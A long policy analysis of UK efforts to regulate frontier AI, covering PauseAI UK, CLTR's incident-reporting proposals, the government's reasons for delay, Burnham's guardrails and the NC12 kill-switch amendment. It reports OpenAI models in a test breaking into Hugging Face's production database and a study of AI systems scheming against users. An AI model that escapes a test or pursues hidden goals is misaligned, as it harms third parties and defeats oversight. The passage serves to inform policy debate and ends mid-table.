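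The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison puts Google in the middle on disclosure of outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both named AISI as a tester and described what it had examined. Google described its outside testing in some detail but did not identify the testers. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4.

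Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was concerned about other companies too, but had picked Google because it was close by; DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British politicians could expect Hassabis, whom the government had knighted, to care what they thought, and Google DeepMind had a better reputation for safety to protect than Meta or xAI. Choosing Google makes sense tactically, but it is a riskier way to improve the whole industry, because companies may conclude that publishing a little attracts more criticism than publishing nothing.

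DeepMind's being based in the UK also gave Parliament a weaker claim than it might seem. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to give their home country's government information too sensitive to publish. Nolan and Kahn point out that Google's home country is the United States.

### A request to one company and a rule for all of them

Miller concluded from the episode that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". That claim is too sweeping if it means that such commitments achieve nothing, because the Seoul text gave the letter's signers a promise to quote and gave Google a reason to insist that it had kept that promise. The weakness was that Google and its critics read "deployment" differently, and no public body had the authority to decide who was right.

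The letter did not ask for such a body. Hassabis could have granted all three of its requests without a vote in Parliament, and could later have reversed his decision. A law would apply to xAI and Meta as well as Google for as long as it stayed in force. The letter was therefore easier for politicians to sign, since they could want Google to keep its word and still oppose regulation.

PauseAI nevertheless saw the letter as a step towards a law, arguing in its background document that holding Google to account would "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". Miller also says the letter helped establish the group's voice in British AI policy.

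Labour's original plan to put the voluntary commitments into statute might have settled this dispute, but only with careful drafting. If Parliament had copied the Seoul wording, Google's lawyers could still have argued about the meaning of "as appropriate" and whether an experimental release was a deployment. The letter's first request, a plain definition of deployment, would probably do more good in a bill than as a promise from Google.

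### From speeches to a liability bill

Some of the letter's signers went on to work with PauseAI UK in Parliament. The group proposed and helped to organise the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted parts of some speeches. Miller believes that the MPs Iqbal Mohamed, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam used its notes. Mohamed and Lake had signed the letter. Other events drew less interest. When a reader pressed Miller about an October screening in Parliament of a documentary on a proposed Californian AI law, he recalled an audience of two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

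In early 2026, the group submitted written evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already before Parliament, and suggested amendments, including a way to report to AISI cyber-attacks that use AI in novel ways. Mohamed tabled one of the group's amendments. Lake did not, though Miller says Lake remained willing to work with the group.

PauseAI UK also began campaigning for an AI liability bill, which Miller considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term. The bill would make developers legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as an attack on national infrastructure, giving them a financial reason to prevent it. As evidence that the danger already exists, PauseAI UK cites a hacker who used commercial AI in February 2026 to breach nine Mexican government agencies and take the data of "195 million citizens".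 That figure is far larger than Mexico's population, so it presumably counts records.

English law may already cover some of this. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has identified a range of circumstances in which businesses could be liable for harm from AI. A new statute would probably matter most when a criminal misuses a model, because the developer could otherwise blame the criminal. But liability is a poor answer to PauseAI's greatest fear, human extinction, because nobody could collect damages afterwards. A company might also go bankrupt long before it had paid for a lesser catastrophe.

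On 23 June 2026, volunteers went to Parliament to ask their MPs to support the bill. Anyone without an appointment could fill in a green card to ask their MP to come out of the chamber and meet them. The event page listed 12 people as going. One supporter who had never written to an MP describes the preparation in *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI UK supplied a policy briefing, an open letter to the Prime Minister for MPs to sign, and an online tool that found the right MP and suggested what to write. The supporter had expected the task to be daunting but found it "shockingly smooth".

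The protests grew faster than the lobbying. The DeepMind protest of June 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and about 300 marched through King's Cross in February 2026. PauseAI UK held the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with AI's existing harms, and Miller thinks each group brought about half the crowd. He estimates that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, but warns against taking the figure seriously.

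On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched again, this time on its own. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether it reached the roughly 700 people implied by a seven-month doubling time. One marcher told a reporter that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people could do it safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The marchers walked from the BBC to Downing Street, whereas in February they had gone from one technology company's office to the next, demanding that chief executives support a pause.

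## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: expert advice on incident reporting and emergency planning

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wants the law to require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government and to let ministers give those companies orders in an emergency. Neither measure would stop anyone from training a more powerful model, so CLTR is asking for much less than ControlAI or PauseAI UK. Unlike them, it works mostly by writing policy papers for the officials and ministers who would have to carry out its proposals.

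### Former officials advising officials

Longterm Wiki's *AI*, an archived copy of CLTR's page on the subject, lists the dangers that concern the think tank, including the use of AI to make bioweapons or spread disinformation, the concentration of power, and untrustworthy AI systems gaining control of important parts of society. Unlike ControlAI, CLTR does not lead with extinction, and most of the dangers it lists are already some government department's responsibility.

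CLTR says on its home page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, that it also runs workshops and helps place outside experts in government. An expert inside a department can help write a policy instead of commenting on it afterwards, though outsiders would struggle to trace their contribution.

Some of CLTR's staff came from the civil service. When it published Ord and Mercer's *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, its chief executive and its director had between them worked at the Department for International Development and the Cabinet Office. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote its main papers on AI incidents and emergencies, had worked at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was later responsible for Labour's promised AI bill. He led a £10 million DSIT programme on AI techniques for analysing disinformation, according to *Tommy Shaffer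 Shane*, a biography by the American think tank CNAS.

The government has paid for at least one piece of CLTR's research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that AISI funded CLTR's 2026 study of misbehaving AI systems. CLTR stated publicly in 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, although public money can make a think tank reluctant to criticise ministers.

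### Incident reporting without a new law

CLTR's work on incidents began with a proposal that DSIT could have adopted without going to Parliament. In June 2024, Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* recommended a system like those in aviation and medicine, where authorities collect reports of failures and investigate them so that others can avoid the same mistakes. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014. He wanted the government to learn about new kinds of harm through a formal process rather than from the news.

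Shaffer Shane defined incidents broadly. His examples included a government system wrongly stopping somebody's benefits or misjudging a student's exam, and criminals using AI to spread disinformation or develop a biological weapon. He also cited an AI system that had encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life in 2023. Some regulators would hear about failures in their own sectors, but he thought their reports would probably miss the new harms from frontier AI. That seems right, because the same model can give a patient dangerous advice and help a hacker, and neither the medical regulator nor the police would see the whole pattern.

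DSIT could use the reports to check whether its approach to regulation was working and to coordinate responses to fast-moving incidents. Smaller failures could also serve as early warnings for AISI.

Shaffer Shane recommended that DSIT start with the government's own use of AI. Public bodies already had a standard for publishing details of the algorithms they use, and DSIT could extend it to cover failures. The department would then ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

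These were modest requests, suited to a Conservative government that had chosen not to legislate on AI. Shaffer Shane presented them as support for the government's policy of regulating AI in the context of its use. But a private developer could still keep an embarrassing failure to itself. Even so, Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean said the proposal made sense but urged caution about the burden on companies, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*.

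### An AI bill for emergencies

CLTR asked for more after Labour promised a bill. On 30 September 2025, during the party's annual conference, it published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, in which Shaffer Shane made 34 proposals. He argued that ministers facing an AI disaster would have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years earlier for other purposes. He told TIME that they might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything".

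Shaffer Shane designed the plan for Britain, which has few frontier developers of its own and does not want a dispute with the US government. He assumed that Britain would not copy the European Union's AI Act, which regulates individual models. Critics in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration regard that approach as hostile to American companies. He said that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want" and preparing for the consequences.

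CLTR's framework has four objectives, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary from the law firm Burges Salmon. One is prevention, which would require both government and companies to manage known threats in a "proportionate" way. TIME's description of the approach as leaving the models themselves unregulated is therefore a little too simple. The other objectives are anticipating threats, rehearsing the response to them and acting quickly when an incident happens. CLTR modelled the framework on Britain's approach to biological security, in which the government plans for possible outbreaks, and cited Covid-19 as a reason to prepare for unlikely disasters.

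The main duties and powers would work as follows.

| Measure | Who would act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | AI companies would notify the government | After a serious AI security incident |
| Demands for information | The government could compel companies to answer | During an emergency |
| Directions | The government could tell companies what to do | During an emergency |
| Restrictions on access | The government could make companies restrict public access to a model | During an emergency, if necessary |
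| Exercises | Officials would rehearse, with leading AI companies taking part | Regularly |
| National AI Security Strategy | The government would publish it | Before any incident |

A minister could order the exercises and the strategy without a new law. The reporting duty and the emergency powers do need one, and they depend on each other. A minister cannot give a sensible order about an incident that nobody has reported, and a report is of limited use if officials can only ask the company to act.

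Much would depend on how Parliament defined "serious". The threshold would have to be high enough to spare officials reports of trivial faults, such as a chatbot giving a bad recipe, but low enough that they hear about a problem before it does great damage. Parliament or ministers would also have to decide which body receives the report, because TIME and Gevao both describe the recipient only as the government. AISI has the technical staff to understand a misbehaving model but no statutory powers, while the National Cyber Security Centre is better placed to deal with an attack on a hospital's network.

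In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database. If CLTR's reporting duty had been in force and had covered tests conducted abroad, OpenAI would have had to tell the British government. Officials could then have demanded to know how the models had escaped and whether any British organisation was at risk. Restricting public access would have achieved little, because the models were running in a test, not serving customers. The government would have needed to direct OpenAI to shut down the test, an order that would be hard to enforce against an American company operating in America.

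Restricting access should work better when the danger comes from customers, for example if terrorists in Britain were using a commercial model to plan an attack. The company would risk losing British users and revenue if it refused to restrict access. But it could not easily help against an attacker using the same model from another country, or one who had downloaded a model that anyone can run on their own computers.

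ControlAI would have a more basic objection, because it believes nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed. By the time a company reported a loss of control, it might be too late for ministers to act. CLTR's plan is better suited to disasters that the country can survive and learn from, which probably include most of those ministers will face in the next few years. Someone who fears extinction could support the plan and still think it far from sufficient.

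### Looking for loss of control in public posts

On 2 February 2026, CLTR announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" to detect real-world cases of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. The next day, it published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*.

In April, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) published the results in *Scheming in the wild*, which defines scheming as "the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems". Researchers had mostly studied scheming through experiments, but a model that deceives people in an artificial test might never do so in ordinary use. The three researchers therefore looked for evidence in conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026.

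The researchers identified nearly 700 incidents, and the number of credible ones grew 4.9-fold over the period, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Some of the behaviour had previously appeared only in experiments, and they reported that many incidents had caused real harm.

This is useful evidence that the problem exists outside laboratories. But according to the magazine, the count included systems that acted against users' intentions "and/or" behaved deceptively, so an AI agent that openly ignored an instruction could qualify. The researchers also relied on what people chose to post. Some of the growth could have come from more people using AI agents, or from more of them sharing the failures.

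Researchers can collect public posts without anyone's permission, but they cannot see an incident inside a company's own testing environment unless the company or its victim discloses it. The Hugging Face breach began in such an environment. This limit strengthens CLTR's case for a law, because a reporting duty would cover these incidents, at least if companies recognised them and complied.

### Good advice and no bill to put it in

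ControlAI can show ministers that more than 100 politicians want a law, but the statement they signed leaves the law's contents almost entirely open. CLTR can give officials a detailed set of duties and powers, but it has no list of supporters with which to embarrass a minister who ignores its proposals. Its method works best when the government has already decided to legislate and needs to know what to put in the law.

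In September 2025, ministers were still promising a comprehensive AI bill, so relying on one seemed reasonable. The subtitle of CLTR's report referred to "the UK AI bill and beyond". About two months later, Liz Kendall told MPs that she was not planning a big, all-encompassing bill. CLTR could do little about the decision, but ministers could still put some of its many separate proposals into other legislation, which they could not have done with a request for a general AI law.

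On 12 October 2026, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend it to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The changes would cover the reporting of "serious incidents and near misses" and reviews of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan also said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

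These plans resemble what CLTR had been recommending since 2024, and its papers may have helped officials to frame them, though nobody has shown that they did. CLTR itself said in 2024 that a broad group of experts, the American and Chinese governments and the EU already favoured incident reporting. PauseAI UK had suggested a reporting amendment to the same bill in early 2026. AI agents' hacks of real organisations over the summer probably did more to persuade ministers than any of this advice.

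CLTR's proposals are also hard to connect with a particular MP or peer. Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment, NC12, also concerned emergencies, as he explained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), but he had worked on it with ControlAI. The best-documented sign of CLTR's standing in government is AISI's decision to fund its research, which suggests that officials valued its evidence but not that ministers accepted its legislative proposals.

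Narayan's plans may also be weaker than CLTR's. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro, for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that incident reporting was still only under consideration and might apply only to the operators of essential services. In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent would not. CLTR wanted the duty to fall on the company, which would usually know more about what its agent had done and might know sooner.

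## The government's case for waiting

Ministers have mostly treated the lack of an AI bill as a question of timing. Keir Starmer's ministers worried about growth and, reportedly, about annoying the US government. By the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham was warning that AI could advance beyond human control, but he wanted other countries to agree on principles before Britain wrote its own law.

### Growth, existing regulators and Washington

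Jackson (2025) writes in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 put innovation first and made little mention of safety. The economic fear is that strict rules would slow the spread of AI or lead companies such as Google and Meta to expand elsewhere. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion.

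Microsoft sells AI, and its estimate concerns slow adoption across the whole economy, whereas Labour had promised duties for only a handful of developers. Those developers had already agreed to safety tests voluntarily, so it is hard to see why they would leave the UK over a law requiring them. The investment argument is stronger against a stricter law, such as one that made companies wait for a licence before training a model.

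On 3 December 2025, Liz Kendall told MPs that she preferred separate measures to one big bill. If existing regulators cover most uses of AI, ministers need only fill the gaps. This reasoning is sensible for chatbots but less convincing for frontier developers, because no regulator covers their work before release. By September 2026, the government was less sure of the argument. A spokesperson said "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

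Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding back the bill to please the Trump administration. That month, the US Vice President, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Jackson reports that Dame Chi Onwurah's committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether such criticism was why the bill had not appeared.

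The government has a respectable case for staying close to the US. Most frontier developers are American, and AISI can test their models only with their consent. If Britain quarrelled with the US government, it could lose some of that access, and with it much of what British officials know about the most powerful systems. But a government that follows this reasoning lets the US decide whether it keeps a manifesto promise.

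The speed of AI development is also a reason to be wary of legislating early. Peter Kyle's 2024 bill dealt mainly with testing before deployment. Two years later, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies were using their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some. A duty that applied only at release would have come too late to cover that use. It would still have applied to the models that reached the public, and Parliament often lets ministers update the technical parts of a law without a new act.

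### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At Labour's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

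Narayan was probably right that nobody is about to build superintelligence in Britain. But the government is trying to attract AI infrastructure, and the more it succeeds, the weaker this reason for waiting becomes.

The copyright argument is worse. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed, and the main obstacle is the cost of obtaining rights to so much data. Copying without permission is unlikely to be a crime, although the owners may sue. Relying on copyright to prevent superintelligence would therefore mean relying on publishers and photo agencies, which might well settle for a licence fee.

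Copyright owners also struggle to use British law when the training happens abroad. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed Breese to Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty alleged that Stability had copied its photographs to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of the claim.

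Narayan's remarks are more useful as an argument for international action. If companies are going to build superintelligence in California or China, a British minister can do little to stop them through domestic regulation.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights asks for a bill

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. It found that the laws which could apply to AI dealt mainly with users and not with designers, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Its bill would:

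- place heavier duties on AI systems and models that carry higher risks;
- prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights;
- require transparency at every stage, from development to use;
- create a single AI regulator with powers of enforcement.

The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his bill to ban superintelligence that same month, but much of the committee's report concerned privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI makes about them. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system would gain more from the committee's bill than from a ban on superintelligence.

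Sobel said that no country, including the UK, had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". If that is right, Britain has good reason to write a better law, but ministers could also argue for waiting because there is no proven model to copy. A bill covering the whole AI supply chain would also take longer to draft than the narrow one Labour promised. A single regulator would have to learn about banking, medicine and policing from the bodies that already oversee them.

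In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a fair answer on privacy, which the Information Commissioner's Office already handles, but it does not address the committee's complaint that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, since keeping the same regulators would not give them that power.

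### Burnham's four guardrails

Ten days after that reply, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked how the government would protect the country from AI that was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Burnham called his answer "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He proposed four principles, which the government calls guardrails:

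- **Control.** People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts, possibly embedded in the companies, check that developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

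Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, and G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of the presidency, and said then that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

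Some of the work will start sooner. AISI plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. The government has offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want independent tests. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget set aside another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

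Burnham had come to the subject recently. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he told the MPs he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so.

He was less forthcoming about a domestic AI bill and gave no timetable. According to Business Quarter's paraphrase of his answer, he thought common international principles should come before further national legislation. He pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers can use to introduce additional requirements, but acknowledged that it does not fully address the challenges of AI. The bill makes organisations such as hospitals and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. It mostly regulates the potential victims of an AI-enabled attack, whereas the guardrails mostly concern developers.

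For now, developers can choose whether to follow the guardrails. As an example, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. That may be true, but a chief executive who wants governments to intervene can still prefer to decide what his own company publishes.

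### The AI Security Institute's warning

Burnham read passages to the committee from a letter he had received the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In it, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether this would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

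The directors relied partly on figures from the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents that each day did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had recorded no case of models developing a new model entirely by themselves, according to Inc. Russia.

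Even partial automation could be dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a missed mistake could affect the next generation of models. AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun, according to Politico's account of the letter, cited in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A government that waits for clear proof before drafting a law might therefore start too late.

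De Zoete and Burnikell cautioned that many of the figures were the companies' own internal estimates, and that AI companies have some interest in making their models look impressive. They added that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. But they thought a marked acceleration was possible as early as 2027. Their remedy for the coming weeks was a modest set of draft voluntary standards on monitoring models, being open about automated research and managing risk.

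### National law first, or a treaty?

Campaigners agree with Burnham that the danger is international, and Lord Hunt has argued that Britain should lead a moratorium on superintelligence. But ControlAI puts national laws before a treaty, while Burnham wants the principles agreed before Britain legislates further.

The LabourList contributor who called for a ban in December 2025 wanted Britain to lead negotiations for an international prohibition while also passing an AI bill at home, probably with AISI as the regulator. On this argument, a British law would strengthen the government's negotiating position because its diplomats could show other countries a working text and evidence of what it had cost. They would also avoid the embarrassment of asking foreign governments to impose rules on companies that Britain had not imposed itself.

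AISI is the campaigners' best precedent for Britain acting first. Britain set it up without waiting for a treaty, and it has inspired similar bodies in the United States and China, according to LabourList. But AISI tests models by invitation, which places few demands on companies or foreign governments. A law restricting what companies could build would place far greater demands on both, and other countries might decide to profit from Britain's restraint. When the European Union tried going first with its AI Act, the Trump administration criticised it.

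Burnham needs American support for a G20 agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member. In September, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US equivalent of Britain's AISI has about an eighth of its budget. Trump could change his mind, or sign an agreement vague enough to suit him. If he refuses, Britain will have delayed its own law without getting an international agreement.

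A strict British law might make him harder to persuade, which is the best diplomatic reason for holding back. This reason is much weaker against light duties on testing and disclosure. Some American executives are asking for rules. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK reports.

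Some supporters of a treaty would not start with a ban. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham in September asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office responded that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world.

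The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* summarises a proposal by Tom Ough of UnHerd. He thinks Britain could gain influence by developing open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expanding its data centres. This might win Britain more attention from Washington and Beijing than a statute would. But ministers would be joining the AI race they were trying to restrain, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

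### What British law can reach

A British law could apply to work done in Britain, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and in British data centres. It could also apply to foreign companies that sell to British customers, as the Online Safety Act already does to foreign services with users in the UK. Parliament could, for example, bar companies from offering a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Anthropic could then no longer withhold a model from AISI, as it reportedly did with Claude Mythos 5.1, and still sell it to British customers.

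Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, made a similar proposal after Burnham's statement. He told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here" because the companies were unlikely to open up voluntarily (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

The condition would work only while companies valued access to Britain more than their secrecy. A developer that refused could withdraw its model, and British hospitals, banks and cyber-defence teams would lose it while their foreign competitors kept it. Hardly any company would leave over a minor duty, such as naming its outside testers, but most American developers presumably would if they had to stop training larger models altogether.

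British law is weakest against the activity that worries AISI most, the use of unreleased models to design their successors. If a company in San Francisco does this, it has sold nothing and done nothing in Britain. Parliament could require any company that sells its older models in Britain to report on its unreleased ones. Officials might then learn of the danger, but they would still need American help to stop it. Burnham is right that Britain cannot solve this part of the problem alone.

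### The cost of waiting until late 2027

A G20 agreement would be a political commitment, so each country would still have to pass a law to give companies duties that a regulator could enforce with fines. If Burnham started on a British bill only after the Manchester summit, it would probably not take effect before the second half of 2028. The next general election is due by August 2029, and a bill that had not passed by then would fall.

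Frontier models could improve a great deal in the meantime. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. ITPro reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months. If it stayed at five months, the length would grow about fivefold in the year between Burnham's statement and the summit. That is far from certain, because trends like this can break, though the strongest models released after February were improving even faster.

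Burnham also told the committee that someone using AI tools had carried out an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A frontier AI law might not have prevented many of these attacks, even though the increase makes delay look reckless. Nobody had established who attacked the department or which tools they used, and criminals can use open-weight models, which their developers no longer control.

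A year's delay would therefore do the most harm to measures that would work even if Britain acted alone. Without a law, AISI will go on testing only the models that companies choose to show it, and developers will have no duty to report dangerous incidents to the government. Burnham has already endorsed prompt reporting and independent checks, so he does not need a summit to decide whether to support them. Delay would do less harm for a ban or a pause, because a British prohibition would leave companies elsewhere free to continue.

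The Straits Times reported that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act. His government could publish a draft bill in the meantime and adjust it to whatever the G20 agrees. Holding Kyle's long-delayed consultation during the G20 presidency would also save months afterwards without committing ministers to a final text.

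## Whether ministers should be able to shut AI systems down in an emergency

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, NC12, to a cyber-security bill already before the Commons rather than wait for an AI bill. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly and other outlets called it a "kill switch".

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill makes organisations that run essential services protect their computer systems and report serious attacks. It brings certain data centres under such rules for the first time, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. It also lets ministers give regulated organisations orders on national security grounds.

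The bill suited campaigners because frontier AI runs in data centres, and a power to close data centres fell within the bill's subject. The government had also given the bill parliamentary time.

### A power with preparations attached

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations "may confer" what it calls last-resort powers on the Secretary of State. A minister would have had to make those regulations before having these powers, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them.

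With the regulations in place, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a computer network or system relevant to the bill;
- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously;
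- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This definition covers a human hacker using AI as well as an AI acting alone. It leaves out some disasters that campaigners fear, since a terrorist who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen has not compromised any network.

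NC12 may also leave out unreleased models, because it counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, have access to it. On a literal reading, a company's private test model could attack a hospital from a British data centre without the attack counting as an "emergency". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, four months after Sobel tabled the amendment, came from a test of this kind.

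The regulations would have required data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown order by installing the necessary equipment, setting up a secure channel to the minister, and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to complete a review before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence. Ignoring a shutdown order was not expressly an offence, though the regulations could presumably have made it one. If officials closed a site themselves, its operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

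Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have had to report it to Parliament with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. These requirements are stricter than the government's plan for national security orders under the bill itself. In February, a minister told MPs that Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted orders. He then wrote to them that giving Parliament copies was the "default position", but that national security might sometimes prevent it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

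NC12 would also have required a report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. The report had to cover hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyber-attacks, and the development of systems that could escape human oversight and "upend international stability", including "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". This wording gives superintelligence as one example of a wider category, although ControlAI presents it as a definition of superintelligence, perhaps the first in any law. The report would have been compulsory even if ministers never wrote the shutdown regulations, so even a sceptical minister would have had to report to Parliament on superintelligence. That duty may have mattered as much to ControlAI as the shutdown power.

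### Twelve sponsors and no vote

ControlAI says it worked with Sobel to propose NC12. On its page about its UK work, it says it advised on the amendment. It does not claim in either statement to have written the text.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment. Seven were Labour, including Dawn Butler and John McDonnell. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Lake, Mohamed and Swayne had also signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind.

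Sobel presented the power as a matter of sovereignty, telling the Commons on 2 June that Britain was not truly sovereign while it was "helpless to act in an AI emergency in our country", according to Parallel Parliament. He told The Telegraph that superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. An off switch in British data centres seems a weak defence against such a system, and the power makes more sense as protection against less capable ones.

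MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposed changes, as the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals on which they voted:

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A government strategy on digital sovereignty | 77 | 255 |
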